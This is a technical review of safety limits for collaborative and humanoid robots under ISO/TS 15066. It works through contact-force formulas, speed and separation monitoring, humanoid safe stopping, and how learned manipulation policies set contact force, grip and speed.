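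For the Franka in their test posture, Kirschner and colleagues calculated an effective mass of 2.9 kg by this method, compared with 5.54 kg by the standard's half-mass rule. Zanella and colleagues sampled postures on a 5 cm grid across the arm's workspace, with 20 directions of impact at each. Their average speed limit for a clamped body part corresponds to an effective mass of about 1.7 kg. This supports Benzi and colleagues' complaint that the half-mass rule often greatly overestimates the mass.

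The rule can also set the speed limit too high, in postures where the arm's effective mass is greater than the rule assumes. Zanella and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. The exact method avoids the problem only if the direction of the impact is known in advance and the model of the robot's mass is accurate, which it won't always be when the robot picks up unfamiliar objects. The effective mass also depends on the contact. IFA reports that in many systems it rises when the contact is softer, probably because a softer collision lasts longer and gives more of the arm time to contribute.

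Body parts also have effective masses, which differ from their anatomical masses. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the standard uses 2 kg because some of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The thigh weighs just under 10 kg, but the standard uses 75 kg, the mass of a whole body, because a standing person cannot pull a leg back from an impact.

The model can include padding as a second spring. Svarny and colleagues did this for a commercial robot skin that compresses by up to 16 mm. The skin absorbs energy that would otherwise go into the hand, so the calculated speed limit for the UR10e rises from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s at the 280 N force limit, and from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s at 140 N. Their calculation assumes that the skin compresses fully.

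### Does the formula understate the risk of clamping?

The calculation for the trapped hand used an infinite body mass, but ISO/TS 15066 does not include this step. It distinguishes clamping from free impact only by changing the force limit. An engineer who applied the formula directly to a clamped hand would use 140 N and keep the hand's mass at 0.6 kg, which gives 0.69 m/s, three times the speed allowed by the calculation with infinite mass. If the hand could not move, the model predicts that an impact at that speed would produce about 450 N, well above the limits of 140 N for clamping and 280 N for impact.

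The size of the error depends only on the two masses. The speed is too high by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{m_R}{m_H}}$$

For the Franka arm, this factor is 3.2 for the hand, 2.4 for the neck, 1.9 for the lower arm and 1.07 for the chest or back. The mistake is therefore largest for the hand, the body part most likely to get caught.

Zanella and colleagues say the standard suggests using the calculation with the finite hand mass for quasi-static contact, and they argue that this may underestimate the risk. Svarny and colleagues instead present the formula as one for transient contact, and Kirschner and colleagues state that the specification has no model for quasi-static contact, so engineers have to measure. On that reading, the formula was never meant for clamping, but engineers could easily apply it to clamping because the annex also supplies a clamping force and a hand mass.

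Zanella and colleagues recommend the version with infinite mass wherever clamping is possible. Experiments do not support their argument that it keeps the peak force within the limit whether or not the person can move. *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human–Robot Collisions* (Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann, 2023) explains that when a real arm pins a body part, the resistance causes a speed error, and the motion controller pushes harder to correct it. Once the force passes a set threshold, the robot starts an emergency stop, but it keeps moving while it brakes. The distance the contact point travels while the robot pushes and then brakes determines the peak force.

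A hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm reaches 140 N after 1.9 mm of compression and 280 N after 3.7 mm, so the arm has less than 4 mm to detect the contact and stop. The two-mass formula has no term for reaction time or braking. Byner, Clever and colleagues (2022), who work at the robot maker ABB, extended the formula in *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* so that the permitted speed depends on how sensitively the robot detects collisions. They checked the result in collision tests with an ABB arm.

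### One text, several speed limits

Engineers who accept the formula can still arrive at very different speeds because ISO/TS 15066 is inconsistent about types of contact. Its formal definitions distinguish quasi-static from transient contact only by whether the body part is free to move. Kirschner and colleagues point out that a later passage also describes quasi-static contact as long and transient contact as short.

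Many collaborative arms back away as soon as they detect a collision. If such an arm presses a hand against a table and retreats within half a second, the hand is trapped but only briefly, so the contact meets neither of the later definitions. Kirschner and colleagues quote a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria that would classify this contact as transient because the person can withdraw their hand afterwards. An engineer using the formal definition would call it quasi-static.

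To see how much this matters, Kirschner and colleagues calculated speed limits under different readings and drove four robots into a fixed force-measuring device. The table shows their results for the Franka arm and a trapped hand, with a limit of 280 N in every row. It gives two forces because they tested two positions in the robot's workspace.

| How the engineer models the trapped hand | Permitted speed (m/s) | Measured peak force (N) |
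|---|---|---|
| Contact is brief, so the hand keeps its mass of 0.6 kg | 1.29 | not run, above 500 expected |
| Hand cannot move, robot mass from the standard's rule | 0.40 | 289 and 228 |
| Hand cannot move, robot mass from posture and direction | 0.55 | 413 and 347 |

The first reading allows a speed more than three times as high as the second does for the same robot and accident. The researchers did not run that test because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N that the device could take.

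The other two readings treat the hand as trapped and require measurement, with a limit of either 140 or 280 N. Kirschner and colleagues think the 140 N limit makes a robot that retreats at once unnecessarily slow. DGUV's guidance partly supports them, because it allows the first force peak in a clamp to reach 280 N. If the Franka reliably let go in time, the clamped formula would allow 0.43 m/s instead of 0.22 m/s.

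The measurements give little reason to trust that figure, however. With the hand treated as immovable and robot mass calculated by the standard's rule, all four robots exceeded 280 N in the central position, with peaks from 289 to 427 N. The robots moved about 8% slower than the formula allows for 280 N, so the true gap between predicted and measured force is slightly wider. Using the more exact robot mass made the prediction worse because it permitted a higher speed. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that engineers should not use the formula for this kind of contact.

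They also report that the formula mostly overestimated the forces on a person's back. That result is harder to interpret because the speeds they list for the back are well below what the formula gives with the standard's values. For the Franka, they list 0.63 m/s, but the formula gives about 1.0 m/s.

Other measurements suggest that the formula is sometimes too cautious. Svarny and colleagues recorded 2,250 collisions with three robots, with and without protective skin, and in some settings the force stayed within the limit at up to four times the calculated speed. The calculated speed can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the robot, its posture and its safety settings, so some developers base their speed limits on test collisions instead. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system with a different speed limit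 for each body part. These limits are based on measured forces because the tool and the robot's pose both affect the force of a collision.

### The cost of not knowing what the robot will hit

The table below applies the formula to every body region for the Franka arm without a gripper. The "free" and "clamped" columns use the force limits from the previous section and the standard's rule for robot mass. The last column shows the average speed that Zanella and colleagues calculated for free impacts using the robot's effective mass in each posture and direction.

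| Body region | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Free (m/s) | Clamped (m/s) | Free, exact robot mass (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 150 | 4.4 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Face | 75 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Neck | 50 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 1.62 |
| Back and shoulders | 35 | 40 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Chest | 25 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 1.55 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.74 |
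| Pelvis | 25 | 40 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 1.80 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 30 | 3 | 1.24 | 0.37 | 1.68 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 40 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Hands and fingers | 75 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 2.21 |
| Thighs and knees | 50 | 75 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 1.54 |
| Lower legs | 60 | 75 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

The value of 2.21 m/s for the hand is too high. Zanella and colleagues state that using the standard's robot mass reduces it to 90%, or about 1.99 m/s, but the formula gives 1.39 m/s. A speed of 1.99 m/s would require an impact limit of about 400 N, and so a clamping limit of 200 N, but the clamping limit in DGUV's table is 140 N. With the correct limit, the average would be about 1.5 m/s. Their figures for the chest and skull are also off by about a tenth, while those for the other nine regions agree with the formula to within about 1%.

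These errors don't affect their main finding, which is how much speed a robot loses when it lacks information. Suppose the robot's arm is about to brush someone's upper arm. If the robot has this information, along with its own effective mass and the fact that the person can move away, it may travel at 1.68 m/s on average. With the standard's fixed mass, the limit falls to 1.24 m/s. If the upper arm might be against a wall, it falls to 0.37 m/s. If the robot cannot distinguish an upper arm from a face, the limit for the face applies, which is 0.10 m/s, or about a seventeenth of the original speed. For most of the body, the loss is more than tenfold.

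The speeds in the last column are a little generous. They are averages over many postures and directions, so the safe speed is sometimes lower, and adding a gripper would lower all of them. But the slow end of the range is realistic, since few installations can recognise body parts. Zanella and colleagues say this is partly because the technology is not yet reliable enough and partly because smaller firms prefer something simpler. At 0.10 m/s, a handover that moves a cup 60 cm takes six seconds.

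Factories can recover some of this speed by keeping people's heads out of reach, as DGUV expects them to. Excluding the skull and face about doubles the lowest clamped limit in the table, to 0.22 m/s for the hand. Keeping heads away from a robot is harder in a home, where people bend over tables and children's faces are at table height.

The other way to recover speed is to apply these limits only when the robot is close enough to touch someone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* criticises most force-limiting methods for assuming that contact is always possible, which slows the robot even when nobody is nearby. Some researchers instead have the robot switch between power and force limiting (PFL) and speed and separation monitoring (SSM), depending on its distance from the person.

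## How does speed and separation monitoring keep a robot away from people?

Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the robot has to stop before anyone can touch it, so the limits on contact force and pressure don't apply. At ordinary speeds and stopping times, the distance it has to keep from people, called the protective separation distance, is about a metre. That distance is practical for tasks such as stacking boxes but makes it awkward for a robot to hand someone a cup.

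### Adding up the distance

The protective separation distance is a sum of six terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot travels while the system reacts, before braking starts.
- $S_s$ is how far the robot travels while braking.
- $C$ is the intrusion allowance, for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor registers it.
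- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

If the robot brakes at constant deceleration, its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. The sum then becomes

$$S_p = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot toward each other, $T_r$ is the reaction time and $T_s$ is the stopping time. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses this form and puts the uncertainty in the robot's position at about 0.1 mm, so almost all the uncertainty concerns the person.

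The table works through two cases. Its inputs are illustrative except for the walking speed of 1.6 m/s, which comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective equipment. The standard uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

| | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
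| Reaction time | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Person's travel at 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.0125 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainties, together | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | **1.19 m** | **0.66 m** |

The person's walking makes up about half of the distance in both cases, so slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed reduces the distance by less than half. A robot that is barely moving still needs 0.46 m, because the person keeps walking during the reaction time and the fixed allowances remain. For the faster robot, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m.

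Engineers can also solve the equation for speed, which gives the fastest the robot may move toward a person at a given distance $d$. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual result:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a T_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - a T_r - v_h$$

$a$ is the robot's braking deceleration, and $C$ now covers all the fixed allowances. Their settings were a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.15 s, an allowance of 0.25 m and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s. With these settings, the robot may move at up to 1.41 m/s when the person is 2 m away, 0.56 m/s at 1 m and 0.31 m/s at 0.75 m. It must be stationary at 0.49 m.

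### Finding the person

The sum is only useful if a sensor has found the person. A common arrangement is a laser scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with an inner protective field, whose boundary is at distance $d_0$, and an outer warning field, whose boundary is at $d_1$. Between the two, the robot's speed is its normal speed multiplied by

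$$s(d) = \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

The robot runs at full speed when the warning field is clear, slows steadily as someone approaches, and stops when they enter the protective field. Badly placed fields waste time and floor space, so the system in that paper tracks where operators spend their time, builds a heatmap, and proposes new boundaries.

A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening that triggers a stop when something breaks a beam. Under ISO 13855, its intrusion allowance in millimetres is $8(d - 14)$, where $d$ is now the curtain's resolution, the width of the smallest object it can reliably detect. A resolution of 39 mm gives the 0.2 m allowance in the table.

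Cameras can also locate separate parts of the body. Parma and colleagues tracked 18 points on a person with a stereo camera and used a radar sensor as a second check on the person's position. They note that suppliers have begun to sell certified systems for tracking people in real time, following a 2022 technical specification for vision-based protective devices. In principle, the software calculates a separate distance for each pairing of a robot part with a body part, but the LiDAR study treated the person as one rigid object for simplicity.

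Many of these detectors are neural networks, and their timing matters as much as their accuracy. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the separation distance has to include worst-case computing times and allow for hardware faults for the safety function to reach its required PL or SIL. If a network usually takes 50 milliseconds per image but occasionally takes 200, the calculation has to use 200, which adds 0.39 m to the distance for a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The calculation does not account for people the detector misses entirely.

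*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* points out that other robots and driverless vehicles also enter a robot's workspace. A sensor that cannot distinguish them from people makes the robot slow down unnecessarily. Telling them apart avoids these delays, provided the system never mistakes a person for a machine.

### What changes when a learned policy drives the arm

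The monitor uses the current distance, the robot's speed and a stopping time, which can be measured or set to worst-case values, so it does not need to predict what a learned policy will do next. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes software that calculates, at each moment, the volume that the arm, its tool and any attached part could sweep through if the robot had to stop at that point. Earlier methods usually calculated such volumes for a whole planned movement. The moment-by-moment method suits a learned policy better because the policy has no such plan beyond its current action chunk.

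Using the measured speed can underestimate the required distance, though, because the term $v_r T_r$ assumes that the robot keeps a constant speed during the reaction time, and the next command in a chunk may accelerate it. If the slow robot from the table accelerates at 2.5 m/s², the same rate at which it brakes, it reaches 0.5 m/s after a reaction time of 0.1 s and needs another 0.2 s to stop. The required distance is then 0.87 m instead of 0.66 m. The policy could also turn the arm toward the person during the reaction time. An engineer can avoid both problems by capping the arm's speed and assuming that it always moves at the cap, straight toward the person. The distance is then valid for any command the policy issues, as long as the arm does not exceed the cap.

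The stopping time is harder to determine because it depends on payload and posture. With a fixed program, an integrator can load the real workpiece, find the point on the path where the arm takes longest to stop, and measure there. A robot that follows written instructions might carry an empty cup one minute and a full kettle at arm's length the next. The kettle adds inertia, especially with the arm extended, so the robot takes longer to stop. The safe choice is to use the stopping time for the heaviest permitted load in the worst posture, but this keeps the robot farther from people than necessary for most of its work.

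A separation distance that correctly covers the worst case at installation can later become too short. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists heat, payload, surface conditions, wear and dirty sensors as things that change the inputs to the calculation. In its worked example, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s needs 1.90 m of separation when new. Later, its braking deceleration has fallen from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s², its reaction time has grown by 60 milliseconds and its sensing uncertainty has grown by 0.10 m. The required distance is now 2.86 m, and the weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the 0.96 m increase. A person standing 2.0 m away would be far enough by the original figure but 0.86 m too close by the new one. The numbers are hypothetical, but they suggest that the stopping time needs regular remeasurement.

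### What it costs in task time

Standard SSM can make a robot very slow when people are often nearby. Parma and colleagues simulated a UR10e arm repeating a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours), with a person's recorded movements replayed around it. Under standard SSM, the arm averaged 15% of its programmed speed and completed 41 cycles.

The alternative uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest distance between the person and the robot during a stop, and it lets the arm move slightly off its path. It averaged 81% of programmed speed and completed 789 laps. Another version, which could leave the path without limit, completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of its waypoints, compared with 93% for the more constrained version.

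The ratio of laps is probably not a good guide to other workplaces. A fivefold difference in average speed would normally produce about a fivefold difference in laps, but the reported difference was nineteenfold. The time lost also depends heavily on how often someone is close. The faster method gives up some margin, too. In tests on the real arm, a person sometimes moved toward the robot so quickly that the predicted distance fell below the minimum while the arm was still approaching them, and the arm then braked or reversed. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger fixed allowance, which would reduce the time gained.

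These results come from an arm on a preset path, and there is little evidence on learned policies. Researchers have used similar filters to correct policies trained by trial and error, but Parma and colleagues point out that such filters generally treat obstacles as simple shapes and lack SSM's rules about reaction and stopping. SSM could well disrupt a learned policy more than a preset path. A robot on a preset path can slow down and later continue from the same point, but a learned policy that mostly saw demonstrations at normal speed may respond poorly when a monitor slows the arm or pushes it to one side, because the camera images and joint positions no longer resemble its training data.

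### Handing over a cup

A handover brings the gripper and the person's hand to the same place, but with the inputs in the table, even a very slow robot has to stop 0.46 m away. SSM still allows the robot to stop with the cup held out and wait for the person to take it, because SSM only forbids the robot from reaching a person while it is moving. The robot then can't adjust its position if the person reaches for the wrong spot, and the gripper still has to open with fingers beside it. With fingers that close, the robot has to rely on power and force limiting (PFL).

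*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats speed and separation monitoring (SSM) and power and force limiting (PFL) as caps on the robot's speed, so a controller can combine them by using whichever cap is higher. The SSM cap falls to zero as the person gets closer, while the PFL cap stays above zero because PFL permits contact. With Parma's settings and the 0.22 m/s PFL cap that the previous section calculated for a Franka arm and a trapped hand, the controller switches from SSM to PFL when the person is about 0.67 m away. Approving the step "move the cup to the person" therefore also means accepting that contact becomes permitted partway through.

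Slowing to a safe contact speed saves little distance compared with stopping. If the faster robot in the table brakes to 0.22 m/s instead of to zero, it has to start reacting at 1.08 m rather than 1.19 m. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* leaves out the stopping term because its system is meant to slow the robot without halting it. That seems optimistic, since the braking phase in this example accounts for about half a metre (0.14 m of robot travel and 0.37 m of walking).

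A robot can also work closer to people if its designers assume that people move more slowly. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), virtual springs and dampers push a robot arm away from a person's hands, and push harder when the hands approach quickly. The researchers assumed a human speed of 0.8 m/s and a robot speed of 0.3 m/s for their small workspace. With their other inputs and steady braking, these speeds give a separation distance of about 0.35 m. The 2.0 m/s that ISO 13855 sets for a reaching hand would raise it to about 0.63 m, which is most of an adult's reach. The researchers also measured how long the robot spent closer than their own separation distance, which is a sensible check for any task of this kind.

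### Robots that can fall over

Stopping is safe for an arm bolted to a bench, because its brakes lock and hold it in place if it loses power. But a walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person it was stopping to protect. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. A walking robot's safe state is standing still and balanced, which requires working power, sensors and balance software.

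Machinery standards categorize stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, a category 1 stop keeps it on until the machine stops and then cuts it, and a category 2 stop leaves it on even after the machine stops. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare a humanoid halting while keeping its balance to category 1, but category 2 seems closer if the robot has to keep balancing afterwards.

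One test used a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 m cell, with a light curtain across the open side. The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the safety controller and its inputs add up to 50 milliseconds, and the wireless link normally takes 30 to 39 milliseconds. The robot then takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, depending partly on where it is in its stride. It can slow quickly with both feet down, but in mid-step it has to put its foot down first. An abrupt halt can topple the robot, so braking harder isn't a solution.

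Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total time at about 1.1 s. A person walks 1.76 m in that time, more than the depth of the cell, even before adding the intrusion allowance and any walking by the robot. Their total assumes the normal wireless delay, but the link can take up to 192 milliseconds before the system treats it as lost. With that delay, the total is nearly 1.3 s and the person covers about 2 m. When the researchers cut the communication in four ways, three times each, the robot reached a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 s. Twelve successes are encouraging but too few to show much about rare failures. The separation calculation also leaves out falls, in which a robot can hit someone roughly as far away as it is tall.

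Some researchers are training neural networks to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a network that predicts whether the robot would stay upright if someone pressed the emergency stop at that moment, so that the robot can avoid states from which it would fall. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a learned stopping policy, with a damped fall for when stopping looks impossible. In simulation, a G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states unlike those in its training and failed from the other 6,500 or so. Ding and colleagues accept that such monitors can reduce the risk but note that the monitors give a probability, not the kind of guarantee that certification requires.

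### How Agility's humanoid lowers itself

Agility Robotics, an American company, has changed how its Digit humanoid stops several times. According to the company's own account, *Built for the Real World*, an early version relied on a safety controller outside the robot and fell when communication failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives that controller's rating as performance level d, the second highest of five. Even so, every Digit Agility had deployed by then worked behind physical barriers.

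Agility is trying to remove the barriers with Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026. The company says in its press release, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), that the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the promotional video, in which Digit drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. An onboard Nvidia computer runs the person detection. Agility calls this cooperative safety and defines it as sharing a space with people "at a safe distance" without barriers, which is much closer to SSM than to permitted contact.

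Lowering the body probably also makes cutting power safer, because a kneeling robot has less far to fall and may stay in place without active balancing. This would fit cooperative safety as McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes it, in which the robot recognises a person and then powers off parts of itself. But kneeling takes time. If it took two seconds, a person walking toward the robot would cover 3.2 m before it finished, so the robot would have to start kneeling early or stop upright first.

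Digit 5, due to ship in 2027, can lift about 23 kg. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) reports that Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot, including a pendant that lets a supervisor stop it. *Built for the Real World* gives no separation distance or stopping time for Digit 5, and a customer would need both to work out how much clear floor to leave around each robot.

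## What determines how hard and how fast a learned policy moves, and why does a plan not show it?

In a handover, the robot has to come within reach of a person's hand, so contact is possible and the force limits apply. Whether the robot stays within them depends on how fast the arm is moving at first touch and how hard it keeps pushing afterwards. Most learned policies output target positions, not speeds or forces. Engineers separately choose the settings that turn those positions into forces, and often the playback speed too.

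### How a position command becomes a force

Many research arms follow the policy's targets under impedance control, in which the low-level controller makes the arm behave like a spring and damper around the commanded position:

$$F = K\,(x_{\text{cmd}} - x) - D\,\dot{x}$$

Here $K$ is the stiffness in newtons per metre, $D$ is the damping, $x_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded position, and $x$ and $\dot{x}$ are the arm's actual position and velocity. In free space the spring pulls the arm to its target. If something blocks the arm, a gap remains between the commanded and actual positions. Once the arm stops moving, the damping term is zero, leaving a steady force equal to the stiffness times the gap.

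With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a target 3 cm beyond the obstacle, the arm presses with 30 N. With 3,000 N/m and 5 cm, it presses with 150 N, above the 140 N limit for a clamped hand.

| Gap between commanded and actual position | Stiffness 1,000 N/m | Stiffness 3,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 30 N | 90 N |
| 5 cm | 50 N | 150 N |

The policy's output is the same across each row. A target 5 cm beyond a trapped hand produces about a third of the permitted force on one controller and more than the permitted force on the other. The controller's stiffness is usually neither an input nor an output of the network, so an engineer can triple it without changing the policy.

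Current VLA models keep issuing position commands when they meet unexpected resistance, which *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a general weakness. Even systems designed around touch mostly work this way. Of the 53 learned systems with force or tactile sensing surveyed in *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), nearly all output action chunks, and only a minority also output a stiffness or a reference force for the controller.

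The spring formula holds up fairly well on real hardware. In *Mind the Gap*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pressed a low-cost arm slowly against a digital scale and compared the force with the gap between commanded and actual position. The gap explained more than 95% of the variation in force. But the effective stiffness differed between a contracted and an extended pose by 60% sideways and 81% vertically, so an engineer can't use a single number to convert gaps into forces on an arm like this.

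To press a stiff button on a microwave, a person steering a robot remotely deliberately commands a position behind the button's surface, and the controller turns the gap between the commanded and actual positions into force. Xu and colleagues trained some policies to copy the arm's actual positions, which end at the surface, and these failed to press the button in all 40 attempts. Policies that copied the operator's commands succeeded in 32 of 40. These policies have in effect learned a force, but they reproduce it only with the controller used during the recordings. If an engineer later doubles the controller's stiffness, the force roughly doubles.

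The type of controller also affects contact force. In *URF* (2026), a policy had to press steadily on a rigid surface. Under admittance control, which converts measured force into position corrections, the force swung between almost zero and about 50 N, and every trial ended in a safety stop. A more spring-like controller avoided most of the swings. Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, put a trained reflex layer between the commands and the joints. When the robot inserted a peg into a hole with 0.02 mm of clearance, the mean estimated contact force fell to less than half the baseline.

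### Grip force

Many policies control the gripper with a single number, which often means only "open" or "close". The gripper then closes until it reaches a preset force. Franka's manual lists a continuous force of 70 N and a maximum of 140 N for its two-finger hand. Robotiq's manual lists an adjustable range of 20 to 235 N for the 2F-85, another gripper common in research.

The command "close" is the same whether a cup or a person's finger is between the pads. At its maximum force, the Franka hand would press on the finger with 140 N, the most the standard allows for clamping, and the Robotiq gripper could exceed that by two thirds. The pressure limit can be stricter than the force limit. Even 70 N exceeds the pressure limit for the most sensitive point on the hand if the contact area is smaller than about 0.37 cm², as it easily could be at the edge of a metal fingertip.

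Other policies command a gripper width, and the grip force then comes from the gap between the commanded and actual widths, much as the arm's force comes from a gap. In Xu's experiments, the operators gripped an electrical plug by commanding a width narrower than the plug. A policy that copied the gripper's actual width held the plug too loosely, and it slipped during every insertion attempt. A policy that copied the commanded width succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts.

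Policies that learn by trial and error can develop a grip force that nobody chose. *FORTH* (2026) notes that grip strength in such systems emerges from the reward for completing the task, and that the recorded force is whatever proved sufficient during training. If the reward only penalises dropping a cup, training does not favour a gentle grip over a hard one.

### Where the pace comes from

A policy trained on demonstrations reproduces their timing along with their path. Operating a robot remotely is slow, so these policies tend to be slow too. *SpeedTuning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from ALOHA, a widely used two-armed system. An operator needs over 15 seconds to cut tape and stick it on a box, and over 22 seconds to put a velcro shoe on someone's foot. People using their own hands need less than 5 seconds for either task.

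Demonstrations can be slow for the robot and still exceed a safety limit. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, analysed demonstrations for a simulated Panda arm (a Franka model) whose controller accepts up to 5 cm of movement per command, 20 times a second, or 1 m/s along each axis. Human operators used between a third and two thirds of that range, so they commanded speeds of very roughly 0.3 to 0.7 m/s. The two-mass formula allows a Franka arm only 0.22 m/s near a trapped hand. The operators also hardly slowed down near the object. Their speed far from it was only 0.88 to 1.33 times their speed close to it.

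The newest training data may make policies faster, because developers increasingly record people working without a robot, using handheld grippers or their bare hands. Shirasaka, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboPace* that human timing doesn't suit robots near contact, because a soft hand can meet an object quickly without harm, while a robot may overshoot.

### Running faster than the demonstration

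Slow robots are expensive, so developers try to speed them up. The simplest way is to play the same chunk back faster. Figure calls this "sport mode" in *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, about its parcel-handling robots. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also speeds up playback, but slows down for delicate steps and uses a stiffer controller to keep the arm on its path. *Time Optimal Execution of Action Chunk Policies Beyond Demonstration Speed* (Kim et al., 2026) recomputes the timing of each chunk so the arm moves as fast as its physical limits allow.

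Other methods change the training. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) compresses the demonstrations and trains a new policy on them. Li and colleagues do the same, but merge consecutive commands only while the controller can still carry out the combined command. Yuan and colleagues keep the original policy unchanged and train a small second network to choose its speed multiplier.

| Work | Method | Reported speed-up |
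|---|---|---|
| Figure | Faster playback | up to 1.5× |
| Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues | Faster playback with a stiffer controller | up to 4× in simulation, 3.2× on real arms |
| Kim et al. | Timing set by the robot's physical limits | up to 4× |
| *DemoSpeedup* | Training on compressed demonstrations | up to 3× |
| Li and colleagues | Compression within the controller's limit | 1.25× to 1.89× |
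| Yuan and colleagues | Learned speed multiplier | over 2.4× |

This research mostly measures success and completion time, so the effect of higher speed on contact force has to be estimated. In the two-mass model, peak force is proportional to speed, so an arm that moves 3.2 times as fast hits with 3.2 times the peak force and about ten times the energy.

Speeding up can also raise the force after first contact. For their real Franka arm, Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues doubled the position gain from the 150 used in recording demonstrations to 300. Their controller multiplies this gain by the arm's inertia, so for an effective mass of 3 kg the stiffness would rise from about 450 to 900 N/m. A 5 cm gap between the arm's commanded and actual positions would produce about 45 N instead of 22 N. That is still modest for a hand, but a faster arm can build up a larger gap before anything stops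 it. *Refinement of Accelerated Demonstrations via Incremental Iterative Reference Learning Control* (2026) warns that the stiff control its method needs can generate excessive contact forces and trigger the robot's protective stop.

Li and colleagues uniformly sped up a trained can-moving policy to 1.25 times its normal speed. While the arm was carrying the can, the commands were already near the controller's limit, and the controller cut about four fifths of them short. During the approach to the can, it cut only 3% short. The speed-up therefore took full effect mainly in the slow movements around the object, where a person's fingers would be in a handover. At double speed, successful runs became only 13% shorter, and the success rate fell by 26 percentage points.

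Fast contact often ruins the task, which gives developers their own reason to avoid it. Figure found that throughput dropped beyond a 50% speed-up because the motions became imprecise and the system needed frequent resets. In a simulated parcel task, *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) compared a learned policy with the scripted expert it had imitated. Both always succeeded at normal speed. At double speed, which the training data included, the expert succeeded in 84% of trials and the learned policy in 53%. Most of the learned policy's failures at that speed were parcels misaligned during insertion.

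Shirasaka and colleagues built on this with software that keeps the path the policy proposes, lets a two-armed robot move quickly in free space, and slows its hands to 0.02 m/s (0.04 m/s for one task) where it predicts contact. The robot succeeded in 32 of 50 trials, against 4 of 50 when it simply played every chunk faster. The two-mass formula gives a peak force of only 13 N on a trapped hand for an arm like the Franka moving at 0.02 m/s, so the low speed that helps the task here would also protect a person.

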